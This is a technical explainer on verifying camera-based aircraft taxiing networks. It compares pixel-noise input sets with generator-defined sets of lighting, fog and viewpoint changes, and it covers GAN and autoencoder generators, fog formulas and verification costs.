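# Verifying aircraft vision networks over lighting, weather and viewpoint changes produced by generative models

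## Why fog and sunlight need a different specification from pixel noise

Some experimental aircraft steer by camera. A neural network, here called the perception network, turns each image into an estimate or a decision, such as how far the aircraft is from the runway centreline, and a controller acts on the result. The estimates must be accurate at noon and at dusk, in clear air and in fog, but no test programme can photograph every combination. One response is verification with generative models, in which an image generator replaces the camera and a proof covers every image it can make within a bounded range of its inputs. The best-studied aircraft case is taxiing in a flight simulator.

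### The taxiing task

Boeing developed TaxiNet, an experimental system for autonomous taxiing, under a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes the system. A camera on the right wing faces forward, and the network uses each image to estimate the aircraft's cross-track position (its offset to the left or right of the centreline) and heading error (the angle between its nose and the direction of the runway). Together these make up the state, which determines the geometry of what the camera sees. A handwritten controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

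Most of the proofs concern a much smaller network for the same job, which Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer designed so that verification tools could handle it (*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, 2020). A Cessna 208B Grand Caravan, simulated in X-Plane 11, rolls at 5 m/s along runway 04 of Grant County International Airport and takes one image a second. Software crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converts the image to grey, divides it into 128 boxes and averages the 16 brightest pixels in each box, which keeps the thin painted lines visible. The result is an 8×16-pixel image with values between 0 and 1. The software then shifts all the values equally so that their mean is 0.5. The network has only 32 ReLU units (a ReLU passes a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero).

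Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, pair this network with the steering law

φ = −0.74 p − 0.44 θ,

where p is the estimated cross-track position in metres, θ the estimated heading error and φ the steering angle. The angles must be in degrees, since an offset of 10 m would otherwise call for more than a full turn of the wheel. An estimate of 2 m off the centreline with no heading error gives about 1.5° of steering back towards it. An error in p or θ goes straight into the steering.

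Ordinary weather and daylight can cause such errors. Fremont and colleagues ran an early version of the full-size TaxiNet more than 4,000 times in X-Plane, varying the starting position, cloud, rain and time of day between 6 am and 6 pm. The aircraft came within 1.5 m of the centreline in ten seconds and stayed there in only 55.2% of the runs, and it left the runway in 9.1%. When they reran the failures with the true position in place of the network's estimates, none recurred, which showed that perception errors had caused them. Performance fluctuated on clear afternoons, even though the images were bright and sharp, because the aircraft's own shadow moved across them. The fluctuations disappeared when the team turned off shadow rendering. Retraining on a wider range of images raised the success rate to 82% or 83%, depending on how the team sampled them. A training set weighted towards the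 start of the runway and a runway intersection, where the network did worst, raised it to 86%. The team says this is still far too low for a safety-critical system, though the prototype was never meant for deployment. Lighting matters enough in this task that *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) splits Boeing's TaxiNet images into a bright set and a dark set and models the network's errors separately on each.

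### What a verifier returns

All of those runs were tests, and a test shows only what happens in the case it tries. Julian and colleagues ran 400 simulations of the small network under four cloud conditions, at random times between 9 am and 3 pm. After 20 seconds the aircraft was on average 0.29 m from the centreline and never more than about 1 m, but these results don't guarantee that it would stay as close in another run.

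A neural network verifier takes a network, a bounded set of inputs and a property of the output, for instance that the estimated cross-track position stays within 1 m of the true one. It tries to determine whether the property holds for every input in the set, including the infinitely many that nobody will ever run. The 2026 edition of the annual competition for these tools awards ten points for a correct proof that the property holds or for a correct counterexample, meaning a specific input that breaks it (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A tool that runs out of time or answers "unknown" gets no points, and one that gives a wrong answer loses 150.

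Verification often ends in "unknown" because most verifiers rely on bound propagation, which computes guaranteed upper and lower limits for each layer of the network in turn. For example, suppose a unit subtracts one pixel from another and applies a ReLU. If both pixels lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and the output between 0 and 0.2. The verifier then uses these limits to compute the next layer's. The final limits always contain the true range of outputs, but they are often too wide because the calculation doesn't keep track of which units rise and fall together. If the limits allow outputs that violate the property, but the verifier can't find an actual input that produces one, the question stays open. Branch and bound then splits the input set, or the on and off cases of a single ReLU, and bounds the parts separately until each is settled or time runs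 out, in which case the result is "unknown". α,β-CROWN, the tool that won in 2026, combines the two techniques.

Julian and colleagues compared random sampling with a verifier called Marabou. They used a search algorithm to disturb the small network's images at every step, changing no pixel by more than 0.035. When the search drew 5,000 random disturbances per image and kept the most harmful, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 m. When Marabou computed the disturbance instead, in roughly the same time, the aircraft passed the 10 m failure line after 21 steps. Random sampling is a poor way to find the worst case in 128 dimensions. The overall method was still a search even with Marabou, so its failure to find a bad sequence of disturbances below a limit of 0.028 does not prove that none exists.

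### Why a pixel-distance ball does not fit

The limit of 0.035 is an example of the usual input set in this field. Its user picks one image x and a small radius δ, and the set contains every image in which no pixel differs from x by more than δ:

{ x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ for every pixel i }.

An ℓ∞ ball is the set of images in which each pixel differs from the original by at most a fixed radius. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) runs 100 verification queries of this kind on each of two small networks that estimate a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centreline, and *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022) uses radii of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.06 on a larger one. The ball is easy to write down and suits some purposes well. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) describes what it captures as unstructured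 random noise. It also captures changes by an attacker who alters pixels one by one.

Fog moves many pixels a long way, and it moves them together. In an invented 128-pixel image, 16 pixels show painted markings at 0.85 and the other 112 show tarmac at 0.45, which gives the required mean of 0.5. Suppose an even haze blends every pixel with the same grey until half the contrast has gone. This is the simplest case, since real fog thickens with distance. The preprocessing cancels any uniform brightening but does not restore contrast, so each pixel ends up at half its former distance from 0.5.

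| Pixels | Clear image | Haze | Another image in the same ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 marking pixels | 0.85 | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| 16 chosen tarmac pixels | 0.45 | 0.475 | 0.625 |
| 96 other tarmac pixels | 0.45 | 0.475 | 0.45 |

Haze changes the markings by 0.175, so a ball around the clear image needs that radius to contain the hazy one. This is about three times the largest radius in the published queries. The last column shows another image in the same ball, with the real markings dimmed by 0.175 and 16 other pixels, which could be anywhere on the tarmac, brightened by the same amount. The mean is still 0.5, but the image now has a second painted line, almost as bright as the first, that no camera over this runway would record in any weather.

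The extra images in the ball can turn a pass into a failure. Suppose the perception network were a weighted sum of the pixels' distances from 0.5, with a weight of +5/32 m on 64 of them, including all the markings, and −5/32 m on the rest. For the clear image, it estimates that the aircraft is 1 m off the centreline. Haze halves every term, so the estimate drops to 0.5 m, an error of 0.5 m. The worst error over the whole ball is 0.175 × 128 × 5/32 = 3.5 m, which puts the estimate 2.5 m off the centreline on the wrong side. If the permitted error is 1 m, this network passes for haze and fails for the ball, but the counterexample gives no information about its error in haze.

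Shrinking the ball doesn't solve the problem. On the same invented image, a radius of 0.06 covers a contrast loss of only 17%. A radius of 0.028, the smallest at which Julian and colleagues could make the small network steer the aircraft off the runway, covers 8%.

Pixel distance also describes viewpoint changes poorly. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a barely noticeable shift or rotation can produce a large pixel distance, while a change with a small pixel distance can remove an important edge. The taxiing problem calls for a set of images that look like this runway, but nobody knows how to define that set pixel by pixel. In *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis*, Katz (2023) names two obstacles: image inputs have many dimensions, and the set of plausible images is not well defined. The number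 of dimensions alone rules out the standard method for proving properties of a whole run, which divides the input space into cells. Halving the range of each of 128 pixels makes about 3.4 × 10³⁸ cells.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still describes work on network verification as mostly concerned with perturbations of bounded size.

### Joining a generator to the perception network

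The haze in the table has a description far shorter than 128 numbers. If t is the share of contrast lost, every hazy version of the image x comes from one formula,

g(t)ᵢ = 0.5 + (1 − t)(xᵢ − 0.5), with t between 0 and 0.5.

The formula is a very small generator. Varying t produces the clear image, the half-contrast image and every image between them, but never the second painted line. A verifier can take t as its input, treat the formula as an extra layer in front of the perception network, and bound the network's estimate over the whole range of t.

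Real fog, low sun and moving shadows have no such formula, so researchers train a neural network to play the same part. In general the generator g takes a state s and some latent variables z, and returns an image g(s, z). The state fixes the geometry. The latent variables account for whatever differs between two images taken at the same state, and their permitted ranges form the latent box. If f is the perception network's estimate of cross-track position, the property to prove reads

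|f(g(s, z)) − p| ≤ e for every state s in a given region and every z in the latent box,

where p is the true cross-track position in s and e the permitted error. The camera has dropped out of the problem. What remains is one longer network that runs from a handful of numbers to an estimate, and existing verifiers accept it provided they can handle the generator's layers.

Researchers outside aviation also use generators to define the set of images a network must handle. Wong and Kolter used a generator that takes an existing picture, rather than a state, and returns a changed version. They trained it on pairs of plain and altered pictures, and the changes it learned included real variation in lighting. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, joined generators of this type to classifiers and verified the result for brightness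 and fog on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. By then Katz and colleagues had applied the approach to taxiing, with the state as an input. Their generator takes cross-track position, heading error and two latent variables, so the combined network has four inputs, while the small taxiing network alone has 128. A safety requirement would also be stated in terms of cross-track position and heading error.

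The latent variables in that study represent differences caused by the aircraft's position along the runway, such as how much of a centreline dash is in view, rather than weather. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) give a latent variable a physical meaning, the sun's altitude from 0° to 90°, but for a car that brakes for an obstacle. They call a generator in this role a perception surrogate.

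Semantic perturbations are changes that have a meaning in the scene, such as thicker fog or a lower sun. A verifier searches the stated ranges for the worst combination of these changes, as an attacker would, but weather and time of day can produce that combination without one. Fremont and colleagues make the same distinction when they contrast their shadow failures, which could easily happen on a real runway, with adversarial examples built pixel by pixel.

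When a generated image set replaces the pixel ball, the proof covers only the images the generator can produce for the allowed states and latent box. Unlike a pixel ball around a real photograph, which contains at least that photograph, a generated set may contain no real images, because a trained generator only approximates its examples. Users of the method therefore have to establish whether the generated images include the real ones, or come close enough, in the conditions where the aircraft will operate. Katz and colleagues measure the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one. Akinwande and colleagues compare generated frames with simulator frames kept out of training, and state that no formal guarantee ties their surrogate to the camera it replaces. If real images do fall outside the set, a further question is what the proof still guarantees when the aircraft's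 camera records one.

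## How a generator is trained to stand in for the camera

The taxiing generator of Katz and colleagues was trained on 10,000 X-Plane images, all from one 200-metre stretch that begins about 300 m down the runway. For each image, the team placed the simulated aircraft at a random cross-track position between −11 and 11 m, with a random heading error between −30° and 30°, then reduced the image to the perception network's 8×16 format. The only label on each image is the aircraft's state, so the latent variables have to capture the remaining differences between images.

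### Adversarial training

Katz and colleagues used a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN), which is a pair of networks with opposed losses. During training, the generator g receives a random number between −1 and 1 for each of its two latent variables z. The discriminator D takes an image and a state and returns the probability that the image came from the simulator. Training lowers two losses in alternation:

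generator: E[log(1 − D(g(s, z), s))]

discriminator: E[log(1 − D(x, s))] + E[log D(g(s, z), s)]

Here x is a simulator image at state s, and E is the average over examples. Suppose D gives a simulator image a probability of 0.9 and a generated one 0.2. The generator's loss is log 0.8, or −0.22, and the discriminator's is log 0.1 + log 0.2, or −3.91. If the generator improves until its image scores 0.6, its loss falls to −0.92 and the discriminator's rises to −2.81. To lower its loss again, the discriminator must detect a remaining flaw in the generated images. Because D also takes the state as input, it can give a low probability to a sharp runway image whose centreline is in the wrong place. Akinwande and colleagues, who retrained this generator from the released code, used binary cross-entropy, a standard loss that pushes both networks in the same directions.

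Neither loss forces the latent variables to represent a particular quantity. The team intended them to represent the aircraft's position along the runway, but the discriminator only tests whether an image is plausible for its state, so training may map the dash positions to the two latent variables in any arrangement. A range of z therefore does not correspond to a range of metres along the runway. The paper mentions lighting among the variations that pixel noise misses, but it leaves other weather conditions and times of day to future work.

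### Distilling the generator for a verifier

Akinwande and colleagues counted 2.76 million parameters in the trained generator, a convolutional network. Most verifiers at the time required fully connected layers with ReLU or similarly simple units, so Katz and colleagues trained a replacement with four hidden layers of 256 units each. With four inputs and 128 outputs, it has about 232,000 parameters, a twelfth of the original number.

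They tried two ways of training it. One put the small network in the generator's place and trained it against the existing discriminator. It ended up producing only views between the dashes, a failure called mode collapse. The other way was distillation, in which a small network learns to copy a large one. The team drew random states and latent values, ran both networks on them, and minimised the average of

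‖g_large(s, z) − g_small(s, z)‖₁ − λ D(g_small(s, z), s), with λ = 0.007.

The first term adds up the pixel differences between the two images, and the second rewards images that the discriminator rates as real. As written, the first term dominates, because an average pixel difference of 0.01 adds 1.28 to the loss, while the second term can subtract at most 0.007. This probably explains why distillation avoided the collapse. Every pair of latent values has its own target image, so the first term penalizes a network that always draws the gap between dashes.

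The small network seems to have lost little in copying the large one. Akinwande and colleagues compared images from both networks with 1,002 simulator images. The root mean square pixel error was 0.0414 for the large network and 0.0407 for the small one, and structural similarity, which equals 1 for identical images, was 0.855 and 0.849. The comparison has two weaknesses. The small network's original teacher had trained on all 10,000 images, including these 1,002, whereas the retrained large network had not. The test also fixed both latent variables at zero, so it did not measure whether the small network preserved the variety of images at a given state.

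Katz and colleagues also compared how the perception network performed on simulator images and generated ones. Its estimates scattered around the true state in much the same way on both, and simulated taxi runs from nine starting positions looked similar. This comparison is more relevant to a proof about steering than visual likeness is, but it still tests only samples. The team discovered only during verification that the generator often drew artefacts when a latent variable was near the end of its range, so they narrowed the range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8.

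### Learning from pairs of images

A GAN never learns which image should result from a particular z. The paired pictures that Wong and Kolter used show a generator the change directly. Their network is a conditional variational autoencoder. Its encoder takes a plain picture x and its altered version x̃, and returns a normal distribution over latent values that could account for the difference. Its decoder g takes a latent value and the plain picture, and tries to rebuild the altered one. A third network, the prior, predicts a distribution over latent values from the plain picture alone. Training maximises

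E[log p(x̃ | z, x)] − KL(q(z | x̃, x) ‖ p(z | x)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution q moves away from the prior p. Without this penalty, the encoder could place the altered pictures far apart in the latent space, and no compact region would contain them all.

After training, the encoder is no longer needed. The learned perturbation set of x is everything the decoder can produce from a ball of latent values:

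S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }.

In practice, the prior shifts and stretches this ball for each picture. Wong and Kolter define two conditions such a set should meet.

- **Necessary subset.** For a pair (x, x̃), the set has approximation error at most δ if it contains some image within distance δ of x̃. Finding the error means searching the ball for the best z.
- **Sufficient likelihood.** The set becomes a probability distribution when z is random within the ball. The condition requires that the average likelihood of x̃ under this distribution be at least a chosen threshold.

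A verifier needs the necessary subset condition, because a proof over S(x) is of little use for fog if no image in S(x) resembles the foggy one. But a set that is far too large can easily satisfy this condition. In the earlier haze example, a pixel ball of radius 0.175 around the clear runway image has zero approximation error for the hazy image, but it also contains the phantom painted line. Sufficient likelihood partly discourages such oversized sets, because a distribution spread over many irrelevant images gives less weight to the real one.

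Wong and Kolter prove that an autoencoder meets both conditions if it is trained well enough. Their first theorem shows that if the decoder rebuilds x̃ with an average squared error of at most ρ when z comes from the encoder's distribution, then some z in the ball rebuilds it with a squared error of at most ρ/(1 − α). Here α is a small probability that also affects the ball's radius. With ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, the bound is 0.53. The radius also grows with the mismatch between encoder and prior. These results hold for pairs on which the trained network reaches those thresholds. They don't cover a kind of fog that is missing from the data, so Wong and Kolter also measure the errors on test pictures.

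They trained one such generator on small photographs with 12 kinds of blur, weather and digital corruption, and another on a thousand scenes under 25 lighting conditions each. The average approximation errors on test pictures were 0.005 and 0.006. Random draws from the set were much further from the target, at 0.029 and 0.049, as expected of a set that contains many different changes. The choice of radius also matters, because it determines how many of the encoded pictures the ball contains. For the corrupted photographs, they reported results at radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, which contain a quarter, half and three quarters of the encoded pictures. Even the largest ball leaves out a quarter of the encodings, although other points inside it may decode to pictures close to the excluded ones.

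A flight simulator could supply the image pairs for a runway by holding the aircraft still and changing the weather. Collecting them with real cameras would be harder, because the aircraft would have to return to exactly the same spot. Such a generator takes a picture as input rather than a state, so each proof covers only the altered versions of one picture. But to follow an aircraft along a taxi run, a verifier needs images for every position the aircraft might reach, including positions where nobody took a picture.

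### Leaving out the state, or the latent variables

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, do not use the state. They train a variational autoencoder on front-camera images from a driving simulator, with a loss that adds the squared reconstruction error to a penalty for departing from a mixture of normal distributions, which lets the latent space form several clusters. Each image comes with the control action recorded for it, such as a left turn, and they enclose the latent points that share an action in a convex region. They then join the decoder to the controller and use the verifier to check whether every point in the left-turn region makes the controller steer left.

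With this approach, the user doesn't have to measure positions and headings, and can see which parts of the latent space lead to which actions. But the property is weaker, because it can specify that the network steers left on images from the left-turn region, but not that an aircraft's cross-track estimate is within 1 m of the truth. A convex region also includes all the points between the encoded images, and a decoder may turn some of those into scenes that no camera would record. For robustness, Parameshwaran and Wang retrain the autoencoder on images with changed brightness, rotation, translation and motion blur. These are edits to existing images, so the result, which is for cars, covers image processing rather than weather.

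Akinwande and colleagues object that autoencoders, like hand-built models of perception, either miss the variation in camera images or become intractable over a whole run. They did not test this objection, since their experiments do not include an autoencoder.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, instead keep the state and drop the latent variables, training a decoder that returns exactly one image per state. They argue that when latent variables have no physical meaning, the user has to choose wide ranges for them, so the verifier must consider many images that the camera never produces, and the computed set of future states becomes larger.

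Their training loss concentrates on the pixels that affect control. A small patch slides over each training image and blanks out what lies beneath it, and the change in the controller's output gives each pixel a weight. The loss is then

(weighted squared pixel error) + λ ‖C(g(s)) − C(x)‖²,

where C is the controller and λ lies between 0.1 and 1. The second term compares the controller's action on the generated image with its action on the real one. A blurry hedge costs little, while a misplaced obstacle costs a lot. On a simulated car-braking task and three simple control games, this generator matched the camera better than a GAN did, and the verified bounds on the safety margin were between 1.9 and 69 times narrower.

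Part of that gain comes from removing inputs, since a smaller image set gives tighter bounds whether or not the missing images were realistic. The approach is sound when the state determines the image, but in the taxiing task it doesn't, because the state omits the position along the runway. Suppose that, for some state, a pixel has the value 0.85 in half the training images, where it shows a dash, and 0.45 in the other half, where it shows bare tarmac. The single output that minimises squared error is 0.65, so the generator always draws a faint dash that the simulator never draws. Adding the position to the state would fix this. Sunlight and fog would also have to be added, and each would then be an input with a range, much like a latent variable but with a label.

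The control term also fits the generator to one controller, so a team that retrains the controller would have to check the generator again and perhaps retrain it. Akinwande and colleagues avoid this by fitting their generator to images alone.

### GAN or diffusion model

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, returned to the GAN for taxiing, using 20,000 X-Plane images and ten latent variables. The generator again has fully connected layers of 256 units and an 8×16 output. They hope the latent variables will capture lighting, surface texture and other features of the surroundings. However, they describe only their driving images as covering different environmental conditions. For the taxiing images they list lateral offsets up to 10 m, heading errors up to 0.5 radians and a constant speed, so their taxiing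 result may not cover changes in weather. In an earlier version of the paper (2025), they distilled the generator from a convolutional GAN, much as Katz and colleagues did, again to reduce the computation needed for verification.

They also tested how many latent variables a generator needs. For each test image, they searched for the z that reproduced it best, using generators with between 2 and 64 latent variables. The average error dropped quickly as the number of latent variables rose, both in taxiing and in the three other tasks they tried. Since the search may miss the best z, the true errors could be lower. But a low error is less impressive when the search has more variables to adjust. A generator with 64 latent variables and 128 pixels has one adjustable number for every two pixels, so it might also reproduce many images that are not runways. The test does not penalize a generator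 for producing such images.

Diffusion models, which underlie many current image generators, are an obvious alternative. A diffusion model φ learns to predict the noise in a noisy image, so subtracting its prediction gives a cleaner image. Used directly, it would need one latent variable per pixel, because its input is an entire image of noise. Ma and colleagues therefore put a further network ψ in front, which expands a short latent vector into a noisy image:

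g(s, z) = ψ(z) − φ(s, ψ(z)).

Taxiing controllers were trained with each type of generator and then verified. Those trained with the GAN followed the centreline better and had higher verified probabilities of staying safe.

This favours the GAN for this purpose, but it does not show that the GAN's images are more faithful. The generator affected both the controller's training and its verification, so the comparison mixes the two effects. The formula also subtracts noise only once, but diffusion models usually produce their best images by repeating this step many times. Each repetition would add another copy of φ to the network that the verifier has to bound. The experiment therefore compares a diffusion model simplified enough for a verifier to handle with a GAN that was already small.

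### Where realism and verification conflict

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, verified generators of three sizes, which gives a rough idea of how much more verification time richer images require. The taxiing generator is the distilled one from Katz and colleagues. The other two produce the view from a car that brakes for a stopped vehicle. The times are for the paper's simplest method, which analyses one control step at a time, and the parameter counts come from Akinwande and colleagues.

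| Generator | Values per image | Generator parameters | Latent box | Total time | Time per cell of the state grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, fully connected | 128 | 232,000 | 2 variables, ±0.8 | 51 hours | 11 seconds |
| Braking, convolutional, grey | 1,024 | 430,000 | 4 variables, ±0.01 | 125 hours | 45 seconds |
| Braking, with attention, colour | 3,072 | 3.86 million | 4 variables, ±0.01 | 2,631 hours | 16 minutes |

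The rows are not a controlled comparison, because the controllers grow along with the generators, the taxiing case used a different verification tool, and the team added up times from machines of different speeds. Still, a colour image of 32×32 pixels is tiny for a camera, and verification at that size already took 16 minutes for each of 10,000 cells. The original taxiing pictures were 200×360 pixels in colour, or 216,000 values. The small taxiing system shrinks them to 128 values as part of its normal operation, so its proof loses nothing by using the smaller images. A perception network that used the full picture would need a generator that produces images of that size, and no published verification comes near it.

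Akinwande and colleagues point out that verifiers bound convolutions, ReLU units and batch normalisation well, the last because it becomes a fixed rescaling once training ends. Bounds on layer normalisation are loose because it divides by a quantity that depends on the input. There is still no efficient way to bound attention, in which the network computes from the input how strongly each part of an image should influence the others. When the team tried the attention-based braking generator at 20 control steps a second, the verification problem did not fit in the memory of an H100, a data-centre processor.

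A larger generator is not always more realistic, however. Akinwande and colleagues also trained a taxiing generator with only 50,000 parameters by fitting it directly to simulator images. Its pixel error was 0.0368, compared with 0.0414 for the GAN, which has 2.76 million parameters. Pixel error favours this method, because a network trained to minimise pixel differences tends towards a typical image for each state, while a GAN is penalised for drawing a crisp dash in the wrong place. Even so, the result suggests that the GAN had many more parameters than it needed for images this small.

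Each added latent variable can make verification harder. A verifier that halves the range of every latent variable once has 4 boxes to check with two variables, 1,024 with ten, and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ with 64. Splitting individual ReLU cases instead can avoid some of this growth, but wide latent ranges loosen the bounds with either method. The easiest remedy is to narrow the latent box, but this can remove most of the variety that the generator learned. Katz and colleagues narrowed theirs to ±0.8, which keeps 64% of the latent box used in training. Cai and colleagues trained their braking generators on latent values from a standard normal distribution, and a random draw of four such values lands inside their ±0.01 box about four times in a billion. Their proofs therefore cover close to one image per state, which is what Geng and colleagues' generator provides by design. Cai and colleagues list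 wider ranges and more latent variables among the extensions that still need faster verification.

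## How lighting, time of day, fog and cloud become generator inputs

The taxiing generator's two latent variables have ranges but no units, so nobody can tell whether a proof over those ranges covers dusk. A named condition can become an input only if each input value corresponds to a known amount of fog or height of the sun. The most direct way to establish this correspondence is to write the condition's effect as a formula. Where no formula exists, a network can learn to translate images from one kind of weather into another, or a generator can train on images labelled with a measured quantity such as the sun's altitude.

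### Which conditions broke TaxiNet

The simulator search by Fremont and colleagues shows which conditions a generator of taxiing images would need as inputs. They used VerifAI, a toolkit that draws test cases from a written description of the environment, runs each one in a simulator and scores the result. Boeing supplied the network but at first didn't tell the testers at Berkeley which images it had been trained on, so they had no hints about its gaps.

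Each test case set the time of day, one of six cloud types and an amount of rain. Two thirds of the cases had no rain. The rest had rain set between 25% and 100%, because X-Plane seemed to draw no rain below about 25%. The aircraft started up to 2,000 m along the runway, up to 8 m from the centreline and up to 30° off the runway's direction. Each run lasted 30 seconds. Successful runs scored above zero, and the score fell as the aircraft strayed further.

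The team explained many of the failures by plotting the score against each condition. Almost every run succeeded in the late morning, but the network consistently failed in the early morning, which the team attributed to dim light. The effect of cloud depended on the hour. At 8 am the network did much worse under dark stratus than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did worse under the clear sky, when the aircraft's shadow was sharp. The aircraft veered off completely between about 1,350 and 1,500 m along the runway, where another runway crosses and interrupts the markings.

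Because of the reversal between 8 am and 2 pm, a generator has to vary time of day and cloud type together in one latent box. Separate proofs, one over time of day under a clear sky and one over cloud types at noon, would not cover the failures under stratus at 8 am.

Retraining improved performance across weather conditions more than it did at the intersection. The share of runs that left the runway fell from 9.1% to 3.9% when the team drew new training images at random, and to 0.6% when it used a sampler that spreads its draws evenly. Performance became consistent across the day and for each cloud type. The training set weighted towards the intersection reduced the share to 0.5%, but the aircraft still typically strayed several metres there and performed worse on the rest of the runway. The team also added 20% more images to the random training set and trained for longer. The success rate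 fell from 82% to 73% when the extra images were of the intersection, but rose to 85% with the same number of general images.

The consistent performance after retraining means only that the sampled runs showed no time of day at which this 2020 prototype performed badly. The team did not vary fog.

### Writing fog as a formula

Fog removes part of the light that travels from the scene to the camera, and it scatters other light into the camera's view. The standard scattering model expresses both effects for each pixel:

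I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd).

J is the pixel's brightness in clear air, I is its brightness in fog, and A is the brightness of the fog itself. d is the distance to whatever the pixel shows, and β is the rate per metre at which the fog removes light. Here t is the share of light that gets through, whereas in the earlier haze formula it was the share of contrast lost.

A common definition of visibility is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. At that distance t = 0.05, so β is ln 20 (about 3) divided by the visibility. A visibility of 600 m gives a β of about 0.005 per metre. For runway markings 300 m away, t is exp(−1.5), or about 0.22. The table shows the effect of this fog, with a brightness of 0.8, on the markings (0.85) and tarmac (0.45) of the earlier invented image when applied before any preprocessing.

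| Distance | t | Marking | Tarmac | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 100 m | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| 300 m | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| 600 m | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.02 |

In clear air the difference is 0.40 at every distance. In this fog, a taxiing aircraft that steers by the nearest lines would lose little contrast, but an aircraft on approach, 1 km from the runway, would have less than 1% of the contrast left.

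β is easy to interpret as a generator input, since the range from 0 to 0.005 covers every visibility from 600 m upwards. Verification is harder than with uniform haze, because t follows a different curve at each pixel as β changes, and bound propagation has to enclose each curve between straight lines. For a pixel 300 m away, the upper line lies as much as 0.14 above the true value of t. Splitting the range of β in half reduces the largest gap to about 0.05, and this adds little computation because there is only one input to split.

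The formula also needs a distance for every pixel. These distances are easier to supply for taxiing, because on a flat runway, with the camera at a fixed height and tilt, the ground at a given pixel is always the same distance away, wherever the aircraft is. One distance map would work for the whole runway, except for objects that rise above the ground. During a landing, the camera's height and tilt change, so the distances depend on the state.

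Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, avoid the need for distances by assuming that haze affects every pixel equally:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC,

where C is the colour of the haze and ε, between 0 and 1, stands for its density. This is the scattering formula with every pixel at the same distance. Since the image x is fixed, the formula is linear in ε, and the Marabou verifier can include it exactly. The team used it on two small networks that recognise German speed-limit signs, so the result is for driving. For 30 images of one speed limit, they found the lowest density at which each network made a mistake.

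The pixel radius at which a network failed was a poor guide to the haze density it could withstand. On one image, both networks failed at a pixel radius of 0.002, but one withstood haze up to a density of 0.451 and the other only up to 0.225. On another image, the network with the smaller pixel radius (0.002 against 0.006) withstood denser haze (0.623 against 0.525).

For all 30 images, the proofs gave the same densities as ordinary testing. This isn't surprising, since a few hundred evenly spaced tests are unlikely to miss a failure when only one input varies. Proofs are more useful when several conditions vary together. Paterson and colleagues also tested larger networks and found that one speed limit seemed almost unaffected by haze, because the networks classified a blank, single-coloured image as that speed limit. Similarly, a taxiing network that outputs "on the centreline" for a blank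 image would pass in the thickest fog if the proof covered only aircraft on the centreline. A fog proof therefore has to cover a range of aircraft states as well as a range of visibilities.

Another way to avoid measuring distance is to add fog in a fixed pattern. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), which tests networks that detect drones, applies a scattering model with more fog towards the centre of the image than near the edges. The pattern, which the study calls a heuristic, makes tests repeatable, but the fog at a given pixel no longer corresponds to a visibility in metres.

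Even with correct distances, the formula misses several features of real fog. It uses one β for the whole scene, so it cannot produce a fog bank that hides the middle of the runway and leaves the far end clear. It dims a runway lamp as it would a patch of bright paint, but real lamps in fog have halos, and the aircraft's own lights brighten the fog in front of the camera. Fog often comes with wet tarmac, which is darker and reflects the sky, but the formula keeps whatever surface J shows. If J is a sunny image, the foggy version keeps a fainter copy of the aircraft's shadow, whereas thick fog would scatter the sunlight and remove the shadow. Shadows caused failures in TaxiNet, so a team would do better to start from images taken under an overcast sky.

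### Translating one kind of weather into another

Snow and rain change a scene in too many ways to describe with a short formula. In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) learn such changes from two collections of images, for example traffic signs in clear weather and in snow. Unlike Wong and Kolter's images, these don't have to be paired, so an airport could record images on clear days and on rainy days.

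The translator G takes a clear image x and a vector δ of eight numbers between 0 and 1. Training chooses G to minimise

distance( P_snow , distribution of G(x, δ) ),

where P_snow is the distribution of the real snowy images, x is a random clear image and δ is random. For most of their experiments, Robey and colleagues use an existing architecture called MUNIT, which combines two autoencoders with two GANs. An encoder separates the content of an image, such as the sign, from everything else, such as the weather. A decoder then combines the content of a clear image with new values of δ and draws a snowy version.

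A translator of this kind is trained for a named condition, such as snow, but has no scale for how severe it is. Robey and colleagues want δ to run from a dusting of snow to a blizzard, but the objective compares only whole distributions, so no particular value of δ has to correspond to light snow. The full range of δ covers roughly the snow found in the second collection. If that collection holds only heavy snow, nothing in the objective requires the translator to produce lighter snow, and a proof over δ would not cover it.

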